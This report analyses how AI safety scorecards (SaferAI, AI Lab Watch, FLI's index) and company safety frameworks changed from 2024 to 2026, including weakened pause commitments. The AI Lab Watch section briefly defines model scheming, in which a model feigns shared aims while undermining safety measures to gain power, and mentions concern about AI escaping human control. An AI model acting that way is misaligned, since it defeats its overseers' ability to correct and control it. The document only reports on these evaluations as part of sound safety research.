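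G42 had unusually good access to the views of the people who would grade it, so its third place is weaker evidence of safety than the same rank would be for another company. G42 may just have taken good advice, and SaferAI publishes its reasons for every score, so critics can check for favouritism. Still, SaferAI would have done better to have someone else score G42's framework. The peer ceiling also depends partly on G42. Without it, the ceiling on the risk committee criterion would fall from 90% to 25%, so the evidence that SaferAI's standard is achievable on that criterion comes from a document that SaferAI worked on.

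### SaferAI's scores since 2024

*Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, SaferAI's October 2024 post about its first ratings, defined "strong" risk management as a score above 4 out of 5. No company came near that score. For those ratings, SaferAI used all the documents companies had made public, including research papers and the system cards published with new models. For the July 2025 round, it switched to percentages and, as Semafor reported, looked only at the companies' frameworks.

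In July 2025 Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. According to news coverage, Anthropic and Google DeepMind scored lower than in 2024, and OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind for second place. Anthropic's earlier score of 2.2 out of 5 is equivalent to 44%, so it seems to have fallen nine percentage points in nine months.

But the two rounds measured different things. Stelling and colleagues mention a 2022 research paper in which Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming, where testers look for dangers without a fixed list. SaferAI could give credit for a paper like that under the 2024 rules, but under the 2025 rules the practice counts only if it is in Anthropic's framework. Anthropic could therefore lose the marks without having stopped the practice.

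SaferAI had sensible reasons for the change. A framework is a standing promise, while a research paper may describe something a company did once, and counting every document favours companies that publish a lot. Both companies whose scores fell have a large body of safety research, so removing that advantage would tend to hurt them. Campos, SaferAI's founder, said that Google had scored comparatively low despite some good safety research because its policies contained few solid commitments. This explains a low score under the new rules but doesn't show that Google had been doing better in 2024. To test for a decline, SaferAI would have to score the 2024 frameworks under the 2025 rules.

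The third set of scores, in the paper by Stelling and colleagues, allows a fairer comparison because SaferAI kept the 65 criteria and the percentage scale. The paper appeared in December 2025, and SaferAI revised it in spring 2026. The scores for OpenAI and Google DeepMind were the same as in July 2025, those for Anthropic and Meta were one point lower, and xAI's was two points lower.

Anthropic's one-point drop is probably noise. The paper grades version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, from May 2025, which was already in force during the July round. If SaferAI graded that version both times, the score fell because the researchers changed their minds or corrected something, while Anthropic's promises stayed the same. xAI's two-point drop is slightly more interesting, because in August 2025 xAI replaced a draft framework with a final version that no longer contained specific capability thresholds.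 Still, two points is not much when another company's score can move by one without any change in the text. SaferAI's comparison of successive versions of the same framework is better evidence of weakening than these totals.

The Future of Life Institute dates a further SaferAI update to July 2026, after Anthropic had released a third version of its framework in February. Comparing scores from before and after that release would at least involve a real change in the document, provided that SaferAI kept its criteria fixed. Anthropic also published a separate compliance framework in December 2025. SaferAI kept grading the older document because it was more comprehensive, but a company that divides its promises between two documents could lose marks because SaferAI reads only one.

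### How AI Lab Watch scored companies

AI Lab Watch depended much more on one person's judgement. On the front page of the version that Stein-Perlman rebuilt in May 2025, AI Lab Watch (2025) gave these scores as of 13 July:

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
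| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% | 0% | 15% | 8% |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
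| Weighted score | 100% | 27% | 21% | 17% | 5% | 3% | 3% | 1% |

Scheming here means that a model pretends to share its developer's aims while undermining safety measures to gain power. Stein-Perlman wanted companies to prepare to prevent scheming, or at least to catch some models that scheme. Extreme security means that, by the time AI greatly speeds up research, a company can protect a model even from a top-priority operation by one of the world's most capable hacking organisations.

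He calculated a company's overall score by multiplying each category score by its weight and adding the results. Anthropic got 0.27 × 44 = 11.9 points from risk assessment and 0.14 × 68 = 9.5 from safety research, which together made up over three quarters of its 27 points. Meta's overall 5% came almost entirely from safety research. Scheming and extreme security together made up a third of the total weight, and no company scored above 8% in either.

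Much of the scorecard thus measured readiness for models that did not exist yet. A company could keep its current chatbot reasonably safe and still score almost nothing in these categories. This is defensible if the main danger comes from future models, as Stein-Perlman believes, but it makes his scores a poor measure of how carefully companies handled the products they were selling.

He weighted each category by how important it currently was for safety and how much the public evidence revealed about it. Security might therefore get a modest weight because outsiders can see so little of it. Since the weights depended on his current view of what mattered, a company's overall score could change simply because that view had changed, which is a problem for anyone who wants panel data.

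Stein-Perlman described the scores and weights as largely judgement calls and wrote, "I endorse the words more than the numbers." When he announced the rebuilt scorecard, one reader called it silly to give scores based on guesswork and asked what 100% or 37% was supposed to mean. Responding to a similar complaint, another reader, who had worked on the site's design, said the numbers helped people find the parts worth reading, such as categories where companies differed a lot. Numbers can reasonably serve that purpose without being precise enough to track a company over time.

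### What readers said about the first version

Readers of the original AI Lab Watch scorecard in 2024 found problems that also apply to other scorecards. Some thought the security scores put companies in the wrong order, because Google has far more experience protecting valuable data than OpenAI or Anthropic. Stein-Perlman agreed that Google's security seemed better, but replied that he couldn't find objective criteria, based on public information, that would reflect this, and asked for suggestions. The scorecard could therefore rank companies in an order that its author doubted.

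Another reader complained that he had given OpenAI no credit for committing 20% of its computing power to a team working on the control of very advanced AI. He replied that the 20% applied only to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and was to be used over four years. Because companies' computing power was growing exponentially, that amount might be quite a small share of OpenAI's total by 2027. A yes-or-no item for such a pledge would not have shown these limits.

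A third reader argued that the site focused too much on AI escaping human control, counted some alignment research several times and gave too many points for voluntary promises that companies could easily break. Stein-Perlman thanked him but disagreed with some of his factual claims. The rebuilt version still gave scheming nearly twice the weight of misuse.

One commenter also thought that a company should get points for a credible plan to adopt safeguards that its current models don't need yet. Stein-Perlman agreed in principle, but said the question didn't matter for now because it wouldn't change any company's score.

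In the comment most relevant to a race, a reader pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic looked best on AI Lab Watch's criteria, although their position in the industry might be worse for safety than Google DeepMind's. Google DeepMind's staff owned shares in a large company that made most of its money elsewhere, so their pay depended less on winning in AI. AI Lab Watch had no category for this kind of pressure, so a researcher would have to measure competition separately to learn whether it had affected the scores.

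### Why AI Lab Watch stopped being useful for tracking change

Stein-Perlman was looking for an institution to take on the site when he launched it in April 2024 with *Introducing AI Lab Watch*. He had originally hoped to attract public attention, but had realised weeks before the launch that he wasn't on track to do so, and he expected someone else to do it soon. SaferAI published its first ratings five months after the launch, and FLI's index followed before the end of the year.

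By the time of the rebuild he was also working on a second website. In AI Lab Watch's *I made a new safety scorecard*, he described it as an analysis of the tests companies run for dangerous capabilities, and said almost nobody else was doing this. The new scorecard dropped the old one's categories for training, deployment and internal governance, so comparing a company's 2024 and 2025 scores can't show whether its practices got better or worse.

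That leaves the four months from the rebuild in May 2025 to September, when he stopped updating the site. He also changed scores on the live page instead of publishing dated editions, so readers need archived copies to see how the scores changed. For instance, Google DeepMind had 21% on 13 July, but Stelling and colleagues cite AI Lab Watch as giving it 20%.

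## Have the FLI grades fallen since 2024?

The average score of the six companies that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) has graded every time is higher than in 2024. It rose from 1.25 in December 2024 to 1.74 a year later, then slipped to 1.63 in July 2026. Seven of eight companies scored lower in the latest edition than in the previous one, which could be an early sign that safety practices are eroding, but xAI and DeepSeek account for most of the drop. FLI also changed the index each time, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise or the fall reflects what companies did.

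### The scores in all four editions

The scores for the first edition come from a two-page summary, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024). The rest come from the full reports. Z.ai appears in the first two editions under its old name, Zhipu AI. On 2 December 2026 the Future of Life Institute still listed the July edition as its latest. It published both of its earlier winter editions in December, so a fifth edition may appear soon.

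| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 (C) | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 1.32 (D+) | 2.10 (C) | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 (D+) | 1.76 (C-) | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 0.65 (F) | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai | 1.11 (D) | 0.62 (F) | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) |
| xAI | 0.75 (D-) | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
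| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 (F) | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 (F) |
| Average of all companies graded | 1.25 | 1.40 | 1.56 | 1.27 |
| Average of the original six | 1.25 | 1.57 | 1.74 | 1.63 |

The original six companies have gained 0.38 points on average since 2024. The average of all companies has barely changed, because the three that FLI added later score so low (0.56 on average) that they cancel out nearly all of this gain. From July 2025 to July 2026, the two averages moved in opposite directions.

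Without Mistral, which FLI had not graded before, the July 2026 average would be 1.39 instead of 1.27. Adding Mistral therefore accounts for about two-fifths of the apparent fall since December 2025.

The last row of the table compares the same companies over time, but without scores for individual indicators, it can't correct for changes in what FLI graded them on.

### Which companies moved

OpenAI has gained the most since 2024 (0.96 points) and overtook Google DeepMind in July 2025. Meta's score has risen in every edition and has doubled overall. Anthropic made nearly all of its gain between the first two editions and has stayed within 0.03 points since. Z.ai's score fell, rose and fell again, and xAI's is now slightly lower than when it started.

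More than four-fifths of the original six companies' net gain came between December 2024 and July 2025. FLI cut the number of indicators from 42 to 33 in the same period, so the change in indicators may explain part of the gain.

The top three companies' scores barely changed between the last two editions. Anthropic lost 0.01 points, OpenAI 0.03 and Google DeepMind 0.07. Meta gained 0.22, while xAI lost 0.52 and DeepSeek 0.55. Axios presented the July 2026 edition as a sign that the companies' voluntary safety system had begun to erode. The evidence for this comes mostly from the leaders' weakened promises to pause development, and hardly at all from their overall scores.

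Both FLI and Axios described the changes at Meta and xAI by rank. Meta rose from sixth to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Ranks are a poor guide here because in December 2025 the companies in fourth to eighth place were all within 0.19 points of each other, and Meta was only 0.07 behind xAI. But xAI's score later fell far too much for these small gaps to explain its drop in rank.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) credits Meta with a more detailed safety framework and more internal and external testing of its models. Meta also answered FLI's survey after skipping the previous two, while xAI skipped it for the first time. xAI's grade fell from D to F in governance and from C to D in information sharing. Survey answers help a lot in these domains, since nearly half the questions are about whistleblowing, so xAI's grades may have fallen partly because it didn't answer. FLI also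 had more serious complaints, including that it found no evidence that xAI has a meaningful safety team.

DeepSeek's fall is harder to explain, because the company had no safety framework in either edition and published so little about its practices that little could get worse. On whistleblowing, some of the July 2026 reviewers found nothing to evaluate at DeepSeek, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation there. If more reviewers take the first view than did last time, DeepSeek's score falls even if its practices haven't changed.

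### How OpenAI lost its plus

OpenAI's grade went from a C+ to a C because its score fell from 2.31 to 2.28, below the 2.3 needed for a C+. Google DeepMind's score fell by more than twice as much, but its grade remained a C.

The trend row in FLI's scorecard can mislead, because it shows an arrow only if a company's letter grade has changed since the last edition. OpenAI gets a downward arrow for losing 0.03 points, while Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud, which lost 0.07 and 0.11, get no arrow.

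The Future of Life Institute rounds grades down, as the exact scores it published for three domains in December 2025 confirm. Google DeepMind scored 2.68 for risk assessment and received a C+, although a B- corresponds to 2.7.

The same decimals suggest that some of the grades came from only a few reviewers. All eight companies' scores for current harms match averages of exactly three letter grades. xAI's 0.57, for example, is 1.7 divided by 3. Probably only three of the eight reviewers graded that domain, which is the minimum FLI allowed. With so few, one reviewer who marked OpenAI down from a C+ to a C- in a single domain could have removed the plus from its overall grade.

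### Which domains moved

FLI has used roughly the same six domains throughout, though it called information sharing "transparency and communication" in 2024. The table below shows average grades for the original six companies, calculated by converting the printed letters into numbers. Because FLI rounds down, these averages are a bit too low and don't show changes too small to alter a letter grade.

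| Domain | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 1.48 | 1.17 | 1.93 | 1.48 |
| Current harms | 1.60 | 1.93 | 1.38 | 1.52 |
| Safety frameworks | 0.45 | 1.32 | 1.70 | 1.73 |
| Existential safety | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Governance | 1.10 | 1.68 | 1.62 | 1.33 |
| Information sharing | 1.17 | 2.33 | 2.18 | 2.00 |

About nine-tenths of the net gain since 2024 is in safety frameworks and information sharing, the domains that cover what companies write down and what they tell outsiders. The grade for risk assessment, which covers the tests companies run, is back at its 2024 level, and the grade for current harms is slightly lower. By FLI's standards, companies' documentation and disclosure have improved a great deal, but there is little sign in these grades that their testing has improved.

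The fall since December 2025 came from risk assessment, governance and information sharing. Grades for safety frameworks held steady, so they don't show the change that worried reviewers most, the weakening of pause commitments, for which they criticised all four leading companies. Anthropic's grade in that domain even rose from a C+ to a B-, though its score may have risen by as little as 0.05 points from 2.65.

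The overall score can also stay steady while many domain grades change. Between the last two editions, Anthropic's letter grade rose in four domains and fell in the other two, while its overall score moved by 0.01.

### What FLI changed between editions

| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Indicators | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
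| Reviewers | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Reviewers new to the panel | – | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Survey questions | More than 34 | 34 | 34 | 35 |

FLI says it holds its indicators "largely stable" so that readers can follow each company over time. That is a fair description of the latest update, which kept all 35 indicators and added only two, on major incidents and military use. Both are in the current harms domain, where the original six companies' average rose slightly, so they can't explain why overall scores fell. They may explain some individual grades. Meta dropped from a D+ to a D- in that domain, and one reviewer cited a $375 million jury finding against it over children's safety, which is the kind of event the incidents indicator covers.

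Comparisons with the first edition are much less reliable than comparisons among the other three, because FLI must have dropped or merged at least nine indicators between December 2024 and July 2025. It called the new set "updated and improved". In December 2025, FLI wrote that it had kept 32 of the previous edition's 34 indicators, but the July 2025 report lists 33, and the two reports have 31 in common. Thirty-one of today's 37 indicators therefore go back to July 2025.

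Even an indicator that FLI kept can change in weight. In December 2025 FLI moved its lobbying indicator from governance, which then had five indicators, to information sharing, which now has ten. If reviewers weight indicators equally within a domain, lobbying's share of the overall score fell from one-thirtieth to one-sixtieth.

The move may also have shifted the governance grades. FLI praised Anthropic for supporting state safety laws and told OpenAI and Google DeepMind to lobby less against them. With lobbying gone from the domain, one would expect Anthropic's governance grade to fall and the other two to rise, even if no company changed its behaviour. Anthropic's grade did fall, from an A- to a B-, while OpenAI's rose from a C- to a C+ and Google DeepMind's from a D to a C-. Other changes may also have helped the two companies that rose. OpenAI had become a public benefit corporation,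 a company with a legal duty to consider more than profit, which reviewers preferred to an ordinary for-profit company, and Google DeepMind had shared details of its whistleblowing policy.

#### Reviewers

Only Krueger, Maharaj, Revanur and Russell have graded in all four editions. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, left after the first edition because he lacked time, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT replaced him. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon, paused for family reasons and hasn't returned. Li and Zeng joined in December 2025. By July 2026, Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman, who runs an AI security programme at Berkeley, had left and Trager had joined.

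FLI describes the latest panel as "largely unchanged", and most of its members did stay. But when only three people grade a domain, replacing one of them can change a company's score. If a reviewer who would have given a company a C is replaced by one who gives it a D+, the company loses 0.23 points in that domain and 0.04 overall, which is more than OpenAI lost between the last two editions. FLI could easily show how much changes in the panel have affected the grades by publishing the average grades of the four permanent members, which wouldn't reveal any one member's grades.

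#### The survey

FLI shortened its survey after the first edition and has kept it nearly the same since, but the companies that answer it have changed. Three of seven companies answered in July 2025, five of eight in December 2025 and five of nine in July 2026. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both skipped the July 2025 survey and answered the next one, which FLI listed among each company's improvements. Answering made them more open, but it doesn't necessarily reflect a change in safety practices, because a company can report a whistleblowing policy that it has had for years.

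#### Benchmarks

In July 2025, FLI's evidence on current harms included a contest, run with the UK's AI Security Institute, in which people attacked AI agents, and a security test by Cisco. Both were one-off exercises that nobody could repeat on newer models. In December 2025, FLI sensibly replaced them with a set of tests from the Center for AI Safety, which ran them on the latest models.

In the same edition, the original six companies' average for current harms fell from 1.93 to 1.38, the largest drop in the domain table. OpenAI went from a B to 1.77, a C-. The new tests may have been harder on it, but FLI also urged it to do more to prevent suicides and psychosis linked to AI, and to be less adversarial towards alleged victims, which suggests that its products were causing more alarm by then. Anthropic's smaller drop in the domain more clearly reflects worse practice. In August 2025 it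 began training on users' conversations by default, after reviewers had praised it in July for not doing so, and FLI says this contributed to its lower score.

#### Chinese companies

FLI admitted in July 2025 that its method was "rather Western-centric", partly because it rewards companies for regulating themselves. In December 2025 it responded by adding the summaries of Chinese rules to the grading sheets. Zeng, who works in Beijing, joined the panel for that edition.

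The grades of the two Chinese companies that FLI had already assessed then rose sharply, Z.ai's by 0.50 points and DeepSeek's by 0.65. The five Western companies' grades rose by 0.11 on average. The gap suggests that much of the Chinese companies' gain came from fairer grading, though Z.ai had also started to let outside testers publish their results uncensored.

This explanation doesn't fit the July 2026 results well. Z.ai lost half of its gain and DeepSeek most of it, even though FLI kept the summaries and Zeng stayed on the panel. In December 2025 reviewers had praised Chinese companies for measures that the law requires, such as labelling AI output. In July 2026 FLI reported the view that leaving existential safety entirely to the government amounts to "complete passivity". Both opinions are reasonable, but a score that depends on which one the reviewers apply isn't a good measure of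 change.

### When reviewers expect more

If reviewers expect more as models become more dangerous, a company's grade can fall without the company becoming less careful, or stay the same even if its practices improve.

The risk assessment grades may be an example of this. In December 2025 FLI reported that no company had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests or run human uplift trials, which are controlled experiments on whether a model helps people cause harm. Anthropic scored 3.18 and OpenAI 3.00, both a B. In July 2026 FLI wrote that the leading companies had "maintained" their testing processes, and it listed nearly the same two failings. Both companies got a C+, so Anthropic's score fell by at least 0.48 points and OpenAI's by at least 0.30.

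Reviewers did have some new complaints. One objected that companies define dangerous capabilities too narrowly, and FLI noted that outside testing of OpenAI's model finished only after the company was already using it widely in-house. But the models had also changed. The July 2026 report opens with Anthropic's Mythos, which found thousands of unknown flaws in almost every major operating system and browser and wrote working attacks on them, some for less than $50 each. Reviewers could reasonably think that tests good enough for the models of 2025 were not good enough for Mythos.

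Reviewers' expectations don't always seem to rise, however. In July 2025 they praised Anthropic as the only company to run a human uplift trial, and gave it 2.5 for risk assessment. By December it had not repeated the trial for its new model. FLI called this a deterioration, but Anthropic's score rose to 3.18. Its other testing may have improved enough to offset this, but outsiders can't check without scores for individual indicators.

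New laws also raise expectations. FLI wrote in December 2025 that rules such as the EU's code of practice and California's SB 53 were "raising the baseline" for responsible behaviour. It added a summary of the EU code to the grading sheets only as context, but reviewers criticised companies for falling short of the code on independent oversight. By July 2026 the sheets also covered laws from California, New York and Illinois.

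Anthropic's overall score has been 2.64, 2.67 and 2.66 in the last three editions. These scores could mean that its safety practices have hardly changed, or that they improved by, say, 0.3 points on a fixed standard while reviewers' expectations rose by the same amount.

Whether a rising standard is a fault depends on what the reader wants to know. To judge whether today's safeguards are good enough, the reader needs a standard that rises with the danger. If a company doubles its testing while its models become ten times as dangerous, the public is probably less safe, and a lower grade would reflect that. But to judge whether safety practices have eroded, the reader needs a fixed standard, and by that standard the same company has improved.

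### A lesson from corruption rankings

The Corruption Perceptions Index has had the same problem for much longer. Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation, has published it since 1995. It scores each country by combining several surveys and assessments in which experts and businesspeople judge how corrupt the country's public sector is.

Until 2011, Transparency International's Corruption Perceptions Index scored countries from 0 to 10, where 10 meant very clean, based on how each source ranked them. A country's score could therefore change because other countries had moved in the rankings or because a source had started covering different countries. In 2012 Transparency International switched to a new method and a scale from 0 to 100, and it warns against comparing scores from before 2012 with later ones.

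For example, New Zealand came first in 2011 with 9.5 and joint first in 2012 with 90. Multiplying the old score by ten would make New Zealand seem to have fallen from 95 to 90 in a year, but that drop would not be evidence of a change in corruption there.

FLI's first edition should carry a similar warning, especially since its scale looks the same as the later ones and readers may compare them carelessly. Anthropic's rise from 2.13 to 2.64 in seven months could be as meaningless as New Zealand's fall. A series starting in July 2025 would be shorter but more reliable, because its editions have 31 indicators in common. In that series, the original six companies have risen by only 0.07 points.

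FLI could also copy two things Transparency International did in 2012. It fixed the formula that converts each source to the common scale, so that later scores would stay comparable, and it publishes a margin of error for each country, so that readers can ignore changes too small to matter. A margin of error could have shown readers whether OpenAI's loss of a plus was meaningful.

Neither step would stop reviewers from expecting more each year. To measure that change, FLI could have its current panel grade some of the July 2025 sheets along with the new ones. If the panel gave Anthropic's 2025 practices 2.34, where the 2025 panel gave them 2.64, that would suggest grading had become 0.30 points stricter, and that Anthropic's practices had improved by about 0.3 points even though its score stayed flat. The test would be imperfect, because reviewers would recognise the old models and might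 remember their old grades. But FLI publishes its sheets in full, so other researchers could run the same test with a fresh panel.

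## Have written safety commitments weakened, and is competition the stated reason?

Several leading companies have weakened their written safety commitments since early 2025, and the most important changes concern promises to pause. Anthropic named competition as a main reason for dropping its promise to pause regardless of what rivals did. Four companies have safety frameworks under which rivals' behaviour can affect the company's own safeguards or thresholds. For most of the smaller changes, the company gave a different reason or none.

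### Why compare two versions of one document?

FLI's scores can change because FLI has changed its indicators or reviewers, or because the reviewers now expect more. Comparing two versions of a company's safety framework avoids most of these problems, as long as the same people apply the same criteria to both. For example, if a company writes in January that outside experts will test its safeguards, and in June that they may test them, one grader might give the January version 75% and a stricter one 50%, but both would give the June version a lower score. Readers can also check the change in wording themselves.

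The method covers only what companies promise. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card (a document describing a model and its test results), although its framework committed it to sharing such results. A comparison of texts would miss this because the promise hadn't changed.

### What xAI and Google DeepMind changed

SaferAI keeps its criteria fixed partly so that it can track companies in this way. xAI and Google DeepMind both replaced their frameworks while its researchers were working on their 2025 study. These are the main changes that cost the two companies marks:

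| Company and subject | Earlier version | Later version | Criteria that lost marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, outside testing | Outside red teams test its safeguards | xAI "may" give outside red teams or government agencies unredacted versions of its publications | Outside checks on safeguards; outside replication of tests; external audit |
| xAI, firmness of wording | "Would" in its commitments; notifies law enforcement "immediately" | "May" throughout, including for law enforcement | Outside checks on safeguards; external audit; escalation procedures; information sharing |
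| Google DeepMind, danger thresholds | Two thresholds for hacking, with numerical benchmarks; for AI research, a substantial speed-up such as a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate | One definition for hacking; a substantial speed-up from "historical rates" | Definition of thresholds; risk tolerance |
| Google DeepMind, monitoring after release | Four named sources of evidence, including misuse incidents and continued testing | "Post-market monitoring" | Monitoring of safeguards |
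| Google DeepMind, governance | Three named councils | "Appropriate governance function" | Advice and challenge |
| Google DeepMind, rivals | No provision | Small increases in risk relative to competitors can justify releasing a model | Risk tolerance |

xAI's versions date from February and August 2025, and Google DeepMind's are 2.0 and 3.0. Google DeepMind also went from saying that it "will" update its safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system's risk is acceptable, to saying that it "may" do so if monitoring shows a need.

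If a model tripled the pace of AI research, outsiders could have said with some confidence that it had crossed Google DeepMind's old threshold. The current threshold uses the word "substantially", so they would have to argue about whether tripling the pace qualifies.

SaferAI's overall scores barely reflect the weakened commitments. Google DeepMind lost marks on four criteria, but its overall score didn't change, probably because it gained marks on others. For instance, version 3.0 of its framework covers harmful manipulation, and Google DeepMind is the only company to cover all four kinds of risk that SaferAI suggests. Stelling and colleagues list only the changes that weakened a commitment, so their comparison shows that some commitments weakened, but not that either framework got worse overall.

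Neither company clearly explained the changes. xAI's timing is suspicious because it dropped its draft capability thresholds a month after releasing Grok 4, which exceeded them on hacking tests. xAI may have decided the thresholds were too low, but it didn't say so.

### What Anthropic promised before version 3

Anthropic calls its safety framework the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

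Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, sets out what would happen if a model needed stronger safeguards that weren't ready:

1. Anthropic would use temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers or keeping it on an isolated network.
2. If that didn't work, it would withdraw the model from use. If the problem was security against theft, it would delete the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.
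3. It would not train a model that was at least as capable until the required security was in place. If a model reached that level during training, it would pause the training.

Anthropic expected to rarely need the second step, and its chief executive and a designated safety officer decided whether safeguards were good enough. But the commitment to pause training was firm and had a stated trigger.

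### What version 3 removed

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. The new version separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the entire industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations on its own. It also dropped its earlier promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what other developers did.

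Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required at least enough security to stop a hostile state from stealing a model that could greatly speed up AI research. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, makes security of that kind a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious security research projects and improve its monitoring and testing.

Some commitments to delay remain, but they depend on competitors. The list first appeared in February, in version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In version 3.4 it reads as follows:

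| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor will have one soon | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safety measures | Match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay until it does |
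| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

"Highly capable" is a demanding standard, met only by models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or that have probably helped to double the pace of AI progress.

The list leaves out a close race against a careless rival, where race dynamics would be strongest. Anthropic has no duty to delay in that situation, although it writes that it would "strongly consider" doing so. According to its log of revisions (Anthropic, 2026), the company added a clearer statement in April that it is free to pause, after readers had found the wording unclear. This did not restore the commitment, because a company is free to pause without a policy.

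### The reasons Anthropic gave

In its policy, Anthropic describes a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for, so its stated reason is competition that it expects.

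In the post announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave three somewhat different reasons:

- The thresholds were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high either.
- Governments had moved slowly on AI safety and were giving priority to competitiveness and economic growth.
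- One company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a report from RAND, a research organisation, which considers its top security standard currently impossible and likely to need help from the national security community.

The third reason is closely related to competition. If a company can't meet a requirement, a promise to pause until it does could mean stopping indefinitely, which is much harder to accept while rivals continue. Anthropic could have kept the promise and defined the future safeguards so loosely that it would always meet them. It says it rejected that option because doing so would have undermined the policy's purpose. That choice at least made the weakening visible, and Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with explaining the change at length.

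Anthropic had loosened its policy before without mentioning rivals. In October 2024 it extended the maximum gap between full rounds of testing from three months to six, because the shorter gap had made teams favour frequent tests over good ones. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level one level in advance, because it thought the promise added needless complexity. In May 2025 it narrowed the range of insiders that its security safeguards had to protect against, arguing that the threat did not warrant broader protection. It first activated those safeguards the same month. Version 3.0 is the only one of the eight revisions up to July 2026 for which Anthropic gave competitors as a reason.

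### Pause commitments at other companies

The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. It noted that some cited conditions about competitors. Its reviewers thought this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Seven months earlier, METR had found conditions for halting both development and deployment in all four companies' frameworks. The two findings are compatible because METR recorded whether a framework contained such conditions, and a company can add exceptions to a condition without removing it.

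OpenAI's record is mixed. Its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), calls the most dangerous level of capability Critical. A model might reach this level in hacking by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI commits to halting development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards.

OpenAI acted on this commitment in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI could not rule out Critical hacking ability in its unreleased model Astra and was slowing the model's development, as its framework required. Fortune (2026) later reported that OpenAI had judged Astra to be Critical and had paused some of its AI development for two weeks, the first time it had done so over safety.

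Two weeks is short, but this is the best evidence so far that a written pause commitment can survive competition. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, said that slowing down voluntarily "worsens your positioning in the race", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*. TechSpot reported that OpenAI now plans to revise the framework, which will show whether the company keeps a rule that has slowed its development.

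### The 2026 calls for a joint pause

Some companies called for a shared pause commitment while weakening their own. In June 2026 Anthropic urged developers to create a way to slow or pause development if AI systems began improving themselves faster than society could manage. The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026) reported that Anthropic also warned that a slowdown by one company could backfire if less cautious developers carried on. OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind supported the option of a pause on similar conditions.

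The Future of Life Institute objects that these proposals don't define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. Outsiders can at least ask about the capability specified in a framework's pause commitment, but these proposals give them nothing comparable to check.

By November, Anthropic's chief executive was arguing for a milder step, an industry-wide slowdown. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed laws that would include limits on how fast AI could improve itself. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

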